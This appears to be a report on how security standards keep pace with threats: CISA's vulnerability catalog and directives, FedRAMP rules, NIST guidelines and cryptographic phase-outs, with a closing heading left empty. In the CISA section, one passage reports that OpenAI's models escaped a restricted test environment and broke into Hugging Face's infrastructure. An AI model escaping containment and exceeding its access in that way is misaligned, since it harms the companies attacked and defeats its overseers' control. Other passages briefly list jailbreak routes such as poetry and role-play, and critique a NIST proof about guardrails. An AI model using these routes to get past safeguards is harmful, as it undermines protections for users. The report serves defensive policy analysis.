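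Other standards took longer to drop the old password rules. NIST's SP 800-53 still required agencies to set a maximum password lifetime until its 2020 revision, so two NIST documents conflicted for three years. The payment card industry's 2022 standard still required a change every 90 days where a password was the only protection, unless the system continually assessed each account's security. The second revision of SP 800-171, which the Defense Department locked into its contracts in 2024, requires suppliers to enforce password complexity.

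FedRAMP almost repeated the mistake on a small scale. Its June 2026 rules included password guidance that cited the 2017 edition of NIST's guidelines, which NIST had replaced the year before. Three weeks later FedRAMP changed the reference to "the most recent" guidelines, so its guidance will follow any future NIST revision without an edit.

The delay at NIST arose largely because nobody had the job of checking, at each new edition, whether any evidence supported the old advice. How often NIST published had little to do with it. A frequently updated AI standard could fail in the same way if it added new attacks every few months but kept a safeguard that no longer works or never did.

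### What NIST's proof proves

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. A guardrail here is any filter or rule meant to stop the system from helping with something forbidden. NIST concluded that developers should give up "one and done" security and instead keep searching for weaknesses and updating their defenses.

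*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Its argument concerns a "checker" that accepts a statement only if it is true and someone supplies a proof the checker can verify.

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt produces a longer one.
2. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for some blocked prompt *x* it is true that "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
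3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some *x*. A search program could then run through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first pair the checker accepts, and output that prompt.
4. The search program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large enough *n*, it is shorter than *n* bits.
5. A program shorter than *n* bits would then output *x*, although the checker had just verified that no such program exists. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even where it is true.

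This is a sound way to show that some truths are beyond any checker. But the truth in question is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would catch it. Vassilev takes *x* from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks, so the system can keep refusing *x* forever without determining the length of the shortest program that prints it.

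Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow. A system that refuses every prompt is a counterexample, because no prompt gets past it, though it is useless. A system that answers only twenty approved questions is another. The theorem doesn't require the system to be useful, meaning that it answers a wide range of ordinary requests, so it can't rule out these cases.

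Vassilev gives a second version for real AI systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so somebody could in principle judge them one at a time, but Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to do this. This is a good reason to expect gaps in any real guardrail, but it is based on limited resources and doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

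The practical conclusion is probably right anyway, because the experimental evidence is much stronger than the theorem. Attackers have got past guardrails with poetry, role-play, extreme politeness and pictures made of keyboard characters, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends constant testing by people who try to break the system, updates to address what they find, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

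No part of that programme follows from the proof. Vassilev writes only that adding newly found prompts to a policy "may be effective". If the theorem did show that every finite set of guardrails has a hole, it would show the same about the set after each update, so a standards committee couldn't use it to decide whether to require new tests every week or every two years. The committee would need to know how quickly attackers find new prompts and how long a fix lasts, both of which are measurable.

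### The price of constant change

Frequent revision can make a rule harder to obey. A company needs to know which text applied on the day it signed a contract or passed an audit, which lawyers would call a matter of legal certainty. Frequent changes also burden mainly small organisations, since a firm with two people working on compliance can't rewrite its procedures every month. For example, FedRAMP told cloud companies in *What's Changing in 2026* that they would have to buy or build software to maintain their security records, in place of the Word and Excel files many had used for years. Schellman, a security assessment firm, warns that anyone who reads FedRAMP's new rules by hand will have to follow chains of cross-references, and recommends loading the rules into a compliance tool or a language model. Large providers already have such tools, but a small one has to pay for them before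 it wins its first government customer.

FedRAMP has tried to limit the damage. In November it moved to monthly updates, usually released in the first week of the month. It gave more than a year's warning of most mandatory changes, and it keeps retired documents in a public archive. One of its earliest and most useful corrections concerned grace periods. Some originally ended with the first independent assessment a company *completed* after a certain date. The rules could therefore have changed partway through an assessment, so FedRAMP replaced "completed" with "started".

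Transition periods also delay improvements. The last grace period ends more than nineteen months after FedRAMP published the rules. That is tolerable for a new document format but would be reckless for a flaw that attackers are already using, so different rules need different deadlines. FedRAMP's exception for urgent updates allows for this, provided that FedRAMP uses it rarely. Since August, FedRAMP has also opened five new requests for comment, including one on cryptography. These are only proposals, but a provider that wants a say in them has to read them.

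The objection is a good argument for making changes predictable but a weak one for making them rare, since a company can plan for two releases a year if it knows which months they will come in. The evidence for this is thin, though. ATT&CK, which no one is required to follow, has kept to its schedule for more than five years. FedRAMP's rules do bind companies, but they won't apply in full until the last grace period ends in February 2028.

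### What the working documents had in common

| Document | What sets the timing | Published since January 2023 | Who has to act on a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | A review expected by 2028 | No new version | Nobody |
| SP 800-53 | Incidents and presidential orders | Releases 5.1.1 and 5.2.0 | Nobody, until NIST changes a baseline |
| ATT&CK | April and October every year | Versions 13 to 20 | Nobody |
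| FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules | Monthly corrections, a new set in 2028 | The rules and twelve updates | Certified cloud companies |

Something forced a decision on each document that changed, whether a release month, a break-in at the Commerce Department or a deadline in a presidential order. NIST's promise to review the AI framework "regularly" does not force a decision before 2028. A date in the title can also create some pressure to revise. NIST puts the year in the name of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, so anyone who opens the 2025 edition in 2027 will see that it is old.

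The owners could also publish a small change on its own. NIST added one control without seeking new approval for the other thousand, and FedRAMP can correct a single rule. The AI framework's numbering allows for small updates, but it has never been used for one. Each of the documents that worked also came with a record of changes, so users could deal with those instead of rereading the whole text.

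The reason for a change matters at least as much as its date. MITRE adds a technique because attackers have used it, and NIST wrote its 2023 control because a stolen key had exposed a gap. The password guidelines went through two editions without a comparable check on old advice, and the White House's instruction on the AI framework didn't depend on new evidence about AI. A useful commitment would name the evidence that triggers a review, such as a new kind of attack or a test that every system now passes, and would cover what to remove as well as what to add.

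Even then, a new entry has to reach the people who are supposed to follow it. Of these four documents, only FedRAMP's can change what a company must do without someone else making a further decision. FedRAMP is also the one that had to promise its users two and a half years of stability.

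## How can a binding rule follow a list that changes every week?

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every software flaw on a list by the date shown beside it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) counts 287 flaws on the list's first day and 1,766 by early November 2026. Each addition required the agencies that used the software to fix the new flaw by its deadline, without CISA having to issue a new order.

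### A fixed duty and a moving list

The order, CISA's *BOD 22-01*, is a "binding operational directive". A federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, issue such directives and requires agencies to comply. The law exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. Private companies don't have to comply unless a contract requires it.

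The list is the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and CISA adds a flaw to it when three conditions hold:

- The flaw has a CVE identifier, a public serial number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw and lets scanning software search for it.
- Reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the software's maker.

The list stays short because CISA adds a flaw only when there is evidence that attackers have used it. When CISA wrote its FAQ on the directive, the national database held more than 160,000 flaws, and CISA said attackers had ever used less than 4% of them. A flaw must also have a remedy to be listed, which keeps CISA from ordering repairs that nobody can make.

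CISA's staff meet the security companies and researchers who report attacks, and search public sources every day. If they doubt a report, they leave the flaw off the catalog and wait for better evidence. Once they have the evidence, they update the catalog within 24 hours. Even NIST's fastest patch to its control catalog took three weeks.

CISA can move this quickly because its 2021 directive already requires agencies to fix flaws that attackers are using. For each new flaw, CISA decides only whether it meets the conditions and when the fix is due. The default deadline was two weeks, or six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021, and CISA could adjust it in cases of grave risk.

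CISA grants no waivers. An agency that can't install a fix in time has to take the system off its network or isolate it. CISA removes an entry from the list only if the vendor's update does more harm than the flaw, and restores the entry once the vendor has fixed the update. Agencies report their progress through a government dashboard that marks listed flaws automatically, so compliance is fairly easy to check. But according to SecurityWeek, the directive did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline.

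### Did the directive make agencies faster?

Bitsight, a company that scans the internet and sells ratings of organisations' security, has estimated how long flaws stayed open after it first saw them. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used its scans of more than a million organisations and reported a median of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones.

The catalog doesn't account for all of that difference. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were rated "critical", the highest severity, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones, and organisations hurry to fix critical flaws anyway. Among critical flaws alone, the listed ones were fixed 2.6 times faster. The ratio was 1.8 for high-severity flaws, and there was almost no difference for medium ones. Listed flaws also have a known remedy, which some unlisted flaws may lack, and news of real attacks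 can prompt organisations to act whether or not CISA lists the flaw. Bitsight could also start timing a fix before CISA had listed the flaw.

Edwards's comparison of federal agencies with other organisations is more useful. Both groups could see the same catalog and deadlines, but only the agencies had to meet the deadlines. On average, agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations did, an absolute gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations 34.2%.

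Some of this gap may come from size, since federal agencies tend to be large and Edwards found that larger organisations fix flaws faster. But the government sector as a whole, which includes states and cities that the directive doesn't bind, was among the slower sectors. The study covered only about a fifth of the catalog, because Bitsight scans from outside and detects mainly systems that face the internet. The study also didn't compare the same agencies before and after 2021.

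The directive probably did speed agencies up, but it's hard to say by how much. In the one-week example, they were still late with nearly half of the flaws. CISA has to send an annual status report on agencies' compliance to the White House budget office, among others, which should contain better data than an outside scan can provide.

More recent figures show patching getting worse. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes two CISA officials, Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring, on Verizon's 2026 annual data breach report. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. That figure can't be compared with Bitsight's 174 days, which come from different data. Verizon's figures also cover organisations in general, so they don't show whether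 federal agencies slowed down too. But they do suggest that publishing a list of urgent flaws is not enough to get most of them fixed.

### Four questions in place of two deadlines

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) identifies it as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". CISA issued a new directive on June 10 and said that it reflected the order's priorities. CISA had already discussed the new deadlines with several agencies, so work on the directive must have begun before that week.

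CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as a reason for the change. Attackers who use AI may need even less time to exploit a flaw after its fix comes out, partly because the fix itself shows them where to look. The directive replaces the old default deadlines with four questions:

- Exposure: can outsiders reach the system over a public network?
- Known exploitation: is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Automation: can an attacker automate every step, from finding targets to breaking in?
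- Control: would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw with an identifier, so agencies have to work out only their own exposure. The four answers can combine in sixteen ways. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that studies software flaws, sets out the deadline for each combination in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. The deadlines range from three days to the next scheduled upgrade.

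The change was visible in October, when attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that the flaws could let hackers take control of government web servers without a password. CISA gave agencies until Thursday, October 29, to fix the flaws. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) warned agencies about the deadline that Tuesday.

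Take one such flaw and assume that it gives an attacker total control. The deadlines under the two directives would be:

| Situation | BOD 22-01 (default) | BOD 26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Public web server, flaw not yet listed | None | 3 days if attackers can automate the attack, otherwise 14 |
| Public web server, flaw listed | Two weeks | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Internal server, flaw listed | Two weeks | 3 days plus the check if attackers can automate the attack, otherwise 14 |
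| Internal server, flaw not listed | None | 60 days if attackers can automate the attack, otherwise the next upgrade |

If CISA listed the flaw on Monday, October 26, the old default would have given agencies until November 9. Under the new table, they would have to make a public web server safe by Thursday, October 29, whether or not attackers can automate the attack. Agencies don't have to follow the whole table until December 7, but the 2021 directive already allowed CISA to shorten the deadline for a single dangerous flaw.

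The check for intruders is new. An update fixes the flaw but doesn't remove someone who has already used it to get in. The law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy summarises CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when the flaw enters the catalog. Within two hours, an agency decides whether it needs the check. During the first day, it copies evidence, including the contents of the computers' memory, before installing the update, because switching a machine off wipes its memory. By the end of the third day, it has a report on what it found.

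The new directive, BOD 26-04, also covers flaws that are not on the list. It replaces CISA's 2021 order, which was tied to proven attacks, and a 2019 directive on serious flaws that CISA's own scans found on internet-facing systems. An unlisted flaw can now have a three-day deadline if the system is exposed, the attack is easy to automate and the attacker would gain total control. A listed flaw must always be fixed within 14 days.

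Because one of the questions is about automation, the rule can respond to better AI without another revision. The sixteen combinations of answers form eight pairs that differ only on automation, and changing that answer from "no" to "yes" shortens the deadline in six of them. If AI agents learn to carry out an attack that used to need a skilled person, CISA can change its answer for that flaw, and the rule will set the deadline using the new answer. This works only if CISA revisits its old answers, and there are a great many of them.

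### Is three days realistic?

CISA's slogan for the new directive is "patch smarter, not harder", meaning that agencies can rush a few repairs if they put off many others. CISA tested this at one large agency. According to Butera, just 1% of the vulnerabilities there fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

That is encouraging, but it comes from a single agency that CISA didn't name, and 1% can still be a lot of work. An agency with 500,000 unfixed cases would have 5,000 urgent ones. Postponing the other repairs frees staff only if they had been making those repairs promptly. BOD 22-01 never required agencies to fix every unlisted flaw, so some of the 60% may already have been waiting for an upgrade.

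AI could also reduce the relief. A repair can wait for the next upgrade only if the flaw is unlisted, the system is not exposed and attackers can't automate the attack. If AI made all such attacks automatable, all those repairs would be due within 60 days, and the agency in CISA's test would have deadlines for most of the work it had put off.

Tod Beardsley, who ran the KEV section at CISA and now works at the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to come up often. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep up that pace today. His view is consistent with CISA's test, because the urgent share can be tiny at any moment while new urgent cases keep arriving. Excluding its first day, the catalog has grown by about 25 entries a month on average.

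Installing an update is also only one step. According to a comment in Security Magazine, a large organisation first has to find the affected machines, test that the update doesn't break anything, get approval and agree on when to switch systems off. Some of those steps protect the public, because a benefits agency that hurriedly installs a faulty update can stop payments as effectively as an attacker could. CISA recognises this danger, and its policy is to remove a flaw from the list when the update for it causes worse problems.

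*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may read them as a schedule for every organisation. CISA is partly responsible for that risk because it has encouraged everyone to adopt similar practices, although a small company may have nobody available to check its servers for intruders within three days.

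### How the new deadlines reached cloud companies

The change soon reached the cloud companies that FedRAMP certifies. FedRAMP's new rules on finding and fixing flaws were originally to become mandatory on June 1, 2027, with a grace period until January 1, 2028. On June 16, six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) published notice NTC-0014, which brought both dates forward. The rules now become mandatory on December 7, 2026, the same day as the agencies' new deadlines. Until March 7, 2027, a company that doesn't comply can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, but FedRAMP will notify all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

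Companies that had expected eighteen months before they could lose their certification now had less than nine. FedRAMP's reason was that its older process relied on monthly scans, which no longer gave agencies enough assurance. A company that scans once a month could miss a three-day deadline before finding the flaw.

FedRAMP could react within a week because it had most of the text ready. It had first proposed the rules in August 2025 and run a public trial from February to May 2026. In NTC-0014, it mainly changed dates. If it had needed to write the rules from scratch, CISA's order would have reached cloud companies much later.

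Citing the directive by number proved less durable than citing the list. Tenable, which sells software for finding flaws, points out that organisations with procedures built around BOD 22-01 now cite a directive that CISA has revoked. Organisations that had written only "the KEV catalog" could leave their text unchanged. According to the notice, FedRAMP's own rule on listed flaws uses the timelines in BOD 26-04, so it may need an edit when CISA next replaces its directive.

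The rules for cloud companies also differ somewhat from those for agencies. A company may reduce the danger from a flaw without fully fixing it, for example by making the affected system unreachable from the internet. It may miss the deadline for a listed flaw if it has valid technical reasons. But it must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they can't. Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud companies, advises them to document their reasons whenever they don't fix a flaw immediately.

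Some companies have objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. In SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responds that companies that can't quickly fix dangerous flaws shouldn't be allowed to sell to federal agencies. That is a defensible condition for handling government data, but when a company stops selling to agencies, those that used its service will need a replacement.

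It is too early to say how many companies will comply. The October version of FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) still ends the grace period on March 7. In a November 10 notice, FedRAMP said it would ask companies about their progress, but neither it nor CISA appears to have published results by early December. The threat to revoke certifications is at least believable. In July FedRAMP (2026) sent companies a test email to see whether their security contacts would answer. It followed up with those that didn't, and told any that still hadn't answered to submit a corrective plan by August 4 or risk losing their certification.

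### Attacks that come before the list

CISA adds a flaw to the catalog only after somebody has used it in an attack, which can be long after a fix is available. *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*, The Record's report on Bitsight's study, mentions a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code, that let attackers take over accounts. GitLab issued a fix in January 2024, and CISA listed the flaw nearly four months later. By then, according to a manager at the software company Synopsys, more than 40% of GitLab installations were still open to attack.

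Attackers can also be faster than any reasonable deadline. CISA cites a study of flaws since 2019. Of those that attackers exploited, 42% were used on the day they became public, and half within two days. Even if CISA had listed them all immediately, a three-day deadline would have come too late for some victims.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to measure how long attacks go on before a fix exists. They combined CISA's catalog with several others and with reports of attacks. For most flaws, the earliest date they could find was the day a catalog listed the flaw, which is weak evidence of when the attacks began. They could tell whether the first recorded attack or the first recorded fix came earlier for 366 flaws. The fix came later in 59 of these, by a median of 7.6 days.

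In most of those 59 cases, the interval runs from the catalog listing to a fix from a distributor, a company such as Red Hat that packages other people's software. The original developer may have fixed the flaw earlier. But an agency that gets its software from the distributor could have no update to install when the flaw is listed, and a three-day deadline would often pass before one arrived. Its only other option would be to isolate the system, which is hard if the public depends on it.

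The new table gives some unlisted flaws a three-day deadline, so Wiley Rein's lawyers are too harsh when they complain that CISA's guidance doesn't deal with flaws that attackers are already using but CISA hasn't listed. The table can't help with flaws that only the attacker knows about, however. SC Media describes an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used previously unknown flaws, so there was no identifier to look up or update to install.

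It would be difficult to copy the catalog for weaknesses in AI models themselves, because they don't easily meet CISA's three conditions. Flaws in the ordinary software around a model can already get identifiers and go on CISA's list. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is harder to catalog, because an attacker can reword it endlessly and people would have to agree on which versions count as the same weakness. The best evidence of its use would often be in the developer's private records, so whoever kept the list would need access to them. A company that uses somebody else's model can't repair it by installing an update on its own servers, so a rule would have to require the developer to fix a listed weakness, while customers limited what the model could do until the fix was ready.

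## What happens when a planned phase-out is overtaken by events?

CISA sets a patch deadline once attackers have begun using a flaw. Encryption needs earlier warning because it takes years to replace, and a spy who has recorded encrypted messages can read them once the method is broken. So NIST announces long in advance when agencies should start avoiding a cryptographic method and when they must stop using it. Everyone can then plan for the change without reopening the standard, provided the method lasts as long as NIST expected.

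### Security strength and the retirement schedule

Cryptographers rate a method by its security strength, which is the amount of work the best known attack would take. At 112 bits, an attacker needs about 2^112 steps, and each further bit doubles the work. RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Its key length, a separate measure, is the number of binary digits in that number. RSA needs long keys because mathematicians know much better ways to factor a number than trying every possibility. A 1,024-bit key gives about 80 bits of strength and a 2,048-bit key about 112. In slides from March, the NIST official Regenscheid (2026) puts 3,072-bit RSA at 128.

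NIST turns these ratings into a schedule in SP 800-131A. Agencies may use an "acceptable" method freely and a "deprecated" one at their own risk. They may not use a "disallowed" one, though NIST sometimes permits "legacy use", meaning reading or checking data protected earlier.

In 2005 NIST planned to retire cryptographic methods with 80-bit security, including 1,024-bit RSA, at the end of 2010, the first major deadline. In January 2011, with many systems still unconverted, it gave agencies until the end of 2013. The extension seems to have done little harm, since the public record for factoring RSA numbers was still below 1,024 bits in September 2026.

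NIST is slow to revise the schedule itself. It released a draft of the third revision of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* in 2024. According to Encryption Consulting, a vendor, the draft would raise the minimum strength from 112 to 128 bits, but the 2019 revision is still in force.

### A short standard that points to a list

FIPS 140-3 is the binding federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. It is only a few pages long. It refers to an ISO/IEC standard for most requirements and to a companion document, SP 800-140C, for the approved algorithms. The Secretary of Commerce has to approve a new FIPS, but NIST can change the companion documents by itself.

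This arrangement was useful under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2, which dates from 2001. NIST announced work on a successor in 2005 and finished it in 2019. In the meantime, it kept updating the annex of approved algorithms, adding the hash function SHA-3, for example, without issuing a new edition. If the hypothetical AI standard with its 500 test questions had the same design, a small body could replace the questions while the committee was still debating the rest of the standard.

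However, FIPS 140-3 refers specifically to the 2012 edition of the ISO/IEC standard, so the 2025 edition doesn't automatically apply to federal modules. Newly listed algorithms also take time to reach products, because a laboratory has to test each module and NIST has to validate it, a process that has often taken more than a year.

### SHA-1: a deadline met with a month to spare

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Signing software signs the fingerprint, so an attacker who can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint (a "collision") can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one. SHA-1, which NIST published in 1995, has 160-bit fingerprints, and finding a collision should take about 2^80 steps.

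In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a collision attack on SHA-1 that needed 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than brute force but still too many for anyone to carry out. In 2006, NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010. It later extended this deadline, along with others, to the end of 2013.

The web took longer to phase out SHA-1. Browsers recognise a website by its certificate, which is signed by a company called a certificate authority. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would reject SHA-1 certificates from January 2017, and the industry's joint forum agreed that authorities would stop issuing them from January 2016. In October 2015 the forum was considering a proposal to let authorities issue them for another year, for customers who weren't ready. That month Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin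 estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, far less than people had assumed, and the proposal's sponsors withdrew it.

On February 23, 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The computation took the equivalent of about 6,500 years on one processor plus 110 years on one graphics chip. Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates about a month earlier. Microsoft's browsers followed in May, after a delay.

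The margin was wider than those dates suggest. Forging a certificate requires a harder kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how both files begin. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin first produced one for SHA-1 in January 2020, when browsers had already been rejecting SHA-1 certificates for years. If the forum had let authorities keep issuing them whenever customers asked, a criminal with less than $100,000 might have been able to impersonate a bank's website.

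Attackers exploited such a delay with MD5, an older hash function. Researchers published collisions for it in 2004, but one Microsoft licensing service was still signing certificates with it years later. The makers of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, used a collision to pass their software off as a Windows update.

SHA-1 is still in use. In December 2022, NIST set a final date of December 31, 2030 for its remaining uses, which is 25 years after the first serious warning. Many of those uses don't depend on collision resistance, which is a fair reason to retire them slowly.

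### Payment cards: two more years

The payment card industry's security council writes rules that card companies impose on shops through contracts. In October 2014 Google researchers published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0, an older protocol for encrypting traffic between a browser and a website. The council issued an unscheduled revision in April 2015. It immediately banned SSL and early versions of its successor, TLS, from new systems, and gave existing systems until June 30, 2016 to stop using them. In December 2015 it postponed that deadline to June 30, 2018.

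Stephen Orfey, the council's general manager, said the change had proved technically simple but commercially difficult. A shop that switched off the old protocols would turn away customers with old phones and browsers.

The council attached conditions to the two-year extension. Payment processors and other service providers still had to offer a secure version by June 2016, and new systems still couldn't use the old protocols. A shop that needed the extension had to write down how it would limit the risk in the meantime and when it would switch.

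No major card theft in those two years appears to have exploited the old protocols. Thieves had easier methods, such as putting malicious software on tills, so the delay probably prevented more in lost sales than it cost in fraud. But it penalised shops that had already paid to meet the 2016 date, and they may take the next deadline less seriously.

Old hardware also complicated the web's timetable for dropping SHA-1. In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay told the browser maker Mozilla that it had missed the cut-off and that thousands of card terminals would stop working. Mozilla allowed a certificate authority to issue a few more SHA-1 certificates for the terminals.

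### How 2035 became 2030 for some systems

A large enough quantum computer, which does not exist yet, could break RSA at any practical key length, along with the newer elliptic-curve methods that do similar jobs. Longer keys therefore wouldn't help, and in August 2024 NIST published three "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

In November 2024, NIST proposed deprecating RSA and elliptic-curve methods with 112 bits of strength after 2030, and disallowing all RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035. At least one person on NIST's mailing list asked why it didn't deprecate everything sooner (discussion under Moody, 2024, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). The final version, published in October 2026 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*), deprecates both families at all approved key sizes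 after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

By then President Trump had brought some dates forward. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, sets out the deadlines in Executive Order 14412, which Trump signed in June. Together with the NSA's purchasing rule, they make the timetable look like this:

| Systems | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | Post-quantum methods from January 1, 2027 |
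| The most sensitive civilian federal systems | Post-quantum methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030, and for signatures by the end of 2031 |
| Other federal systems | Old methods deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 |

Secret keys come before signatures, probably because attackers can store encrypted data now and read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this risk as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration will take, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old method. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some data will become readable too soon. Suppose a hospital needs four years to switch and its records must stay private for 20. A record it sends just before the switch is safe only if the old method holds for 24 years from now. A signature mostly has to hold up when someone checks it, so attackers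 gain less from recording one.

The schedule is tight even without surprises. NIST has observed that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). A transition of that length starting in August 2024 would end between 2034 and 2044. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The gaps included inventories of where agencies use cryptography.

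### What AI found in 2026

NIST and the White House had set these dates with quantum computers in mind. In 2026 the surprises came from AI on ordinary computers.

The first event was an engineering advance. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's coding agent, Devin, and on September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large collections of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

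By the usual rough formula for the best published method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Compared with the 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work, which supports Weis's warning, and a 2,048-bit number more than 20 billion times as much. The records therefore support NIST's decision to retire 1,024-bit RSA in 2013, but by themselves give no reason to hurry to retire 2,048-bit keys.

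On December 2 the NSA advised the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes an accompanying statement from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that British officials confirmed the discovery exists.

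Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that leaves the algorithm in place won't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The NSA's guidance lists some unapproved methods that operators should remove, but officials haven't said that those are the affected ones.

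Both companies now plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out", with critical systems done earlier. If they succeed, they will finish at least three and a half years before the first civilian federal deadline. As of December 5, neither NIST nor the White House appears to have changed an official date.

### Should a date depend on evidence?

A calendar date is very useful for planning equipment purchases. A ministry ordering radios that will last fifteen years needs to know today which methods it may still use in 2035. But whoever sets a date has to guess how long a method will last, and those who set this one did not anticipate December's discoveries.

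Alternatively, the retirement date could depend on evidence, such as falling two years after somebody publicly breaks a weakened version of the method. The factoring record shows why this is risky. It didn't move for six years, then rose by 67 bits in a few weeks once people put AI agents and spare chips to work on it. The pause was due more to low effort than to the limits of the method. A rule tied to the record would have given no warning and then required all the changes at once.

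Evidence can also be secret. Only a small group can check what Anthropic and OpenAI found, so a rule that responded to such findings would have to name someone to judge them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that NIST should speak for the government on this, and that cryptographers should get briefings they are free to discuss. That seems right for civilian systems, because the NSA also spies on foreign communications. This gives it a reason to keep some weaknesses secret, and companies that distrust its motives may ignore a sound warning.

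The best arrangement is probably a fixed final date that can be brought forward if specified kinds of evidence appear. The web's SHA-1 deadline came close to this. Some members of the forum wanted to relax it, but gave up after a new estimate of what an attack would cost. Extending the date should be harder than bringing it forward, and the card industry's conditions for extensions (a written plan and no new systems on the old protocol) are a decent model.

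Bringing a phase-out date forward only helps if a replacement exists. NIST began its search for post-quantum methods in 2016 and took eight years to publish the first standards. If it had waited for proof that the old methods were failing, the NSA would have had nothing to recommend on December 2. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued similarly in July (quoted in Willison, 2026) that the middle of a transition is the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since people can still test the replacements before depending on them.

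### Building systems so that an algorithm can be swapped

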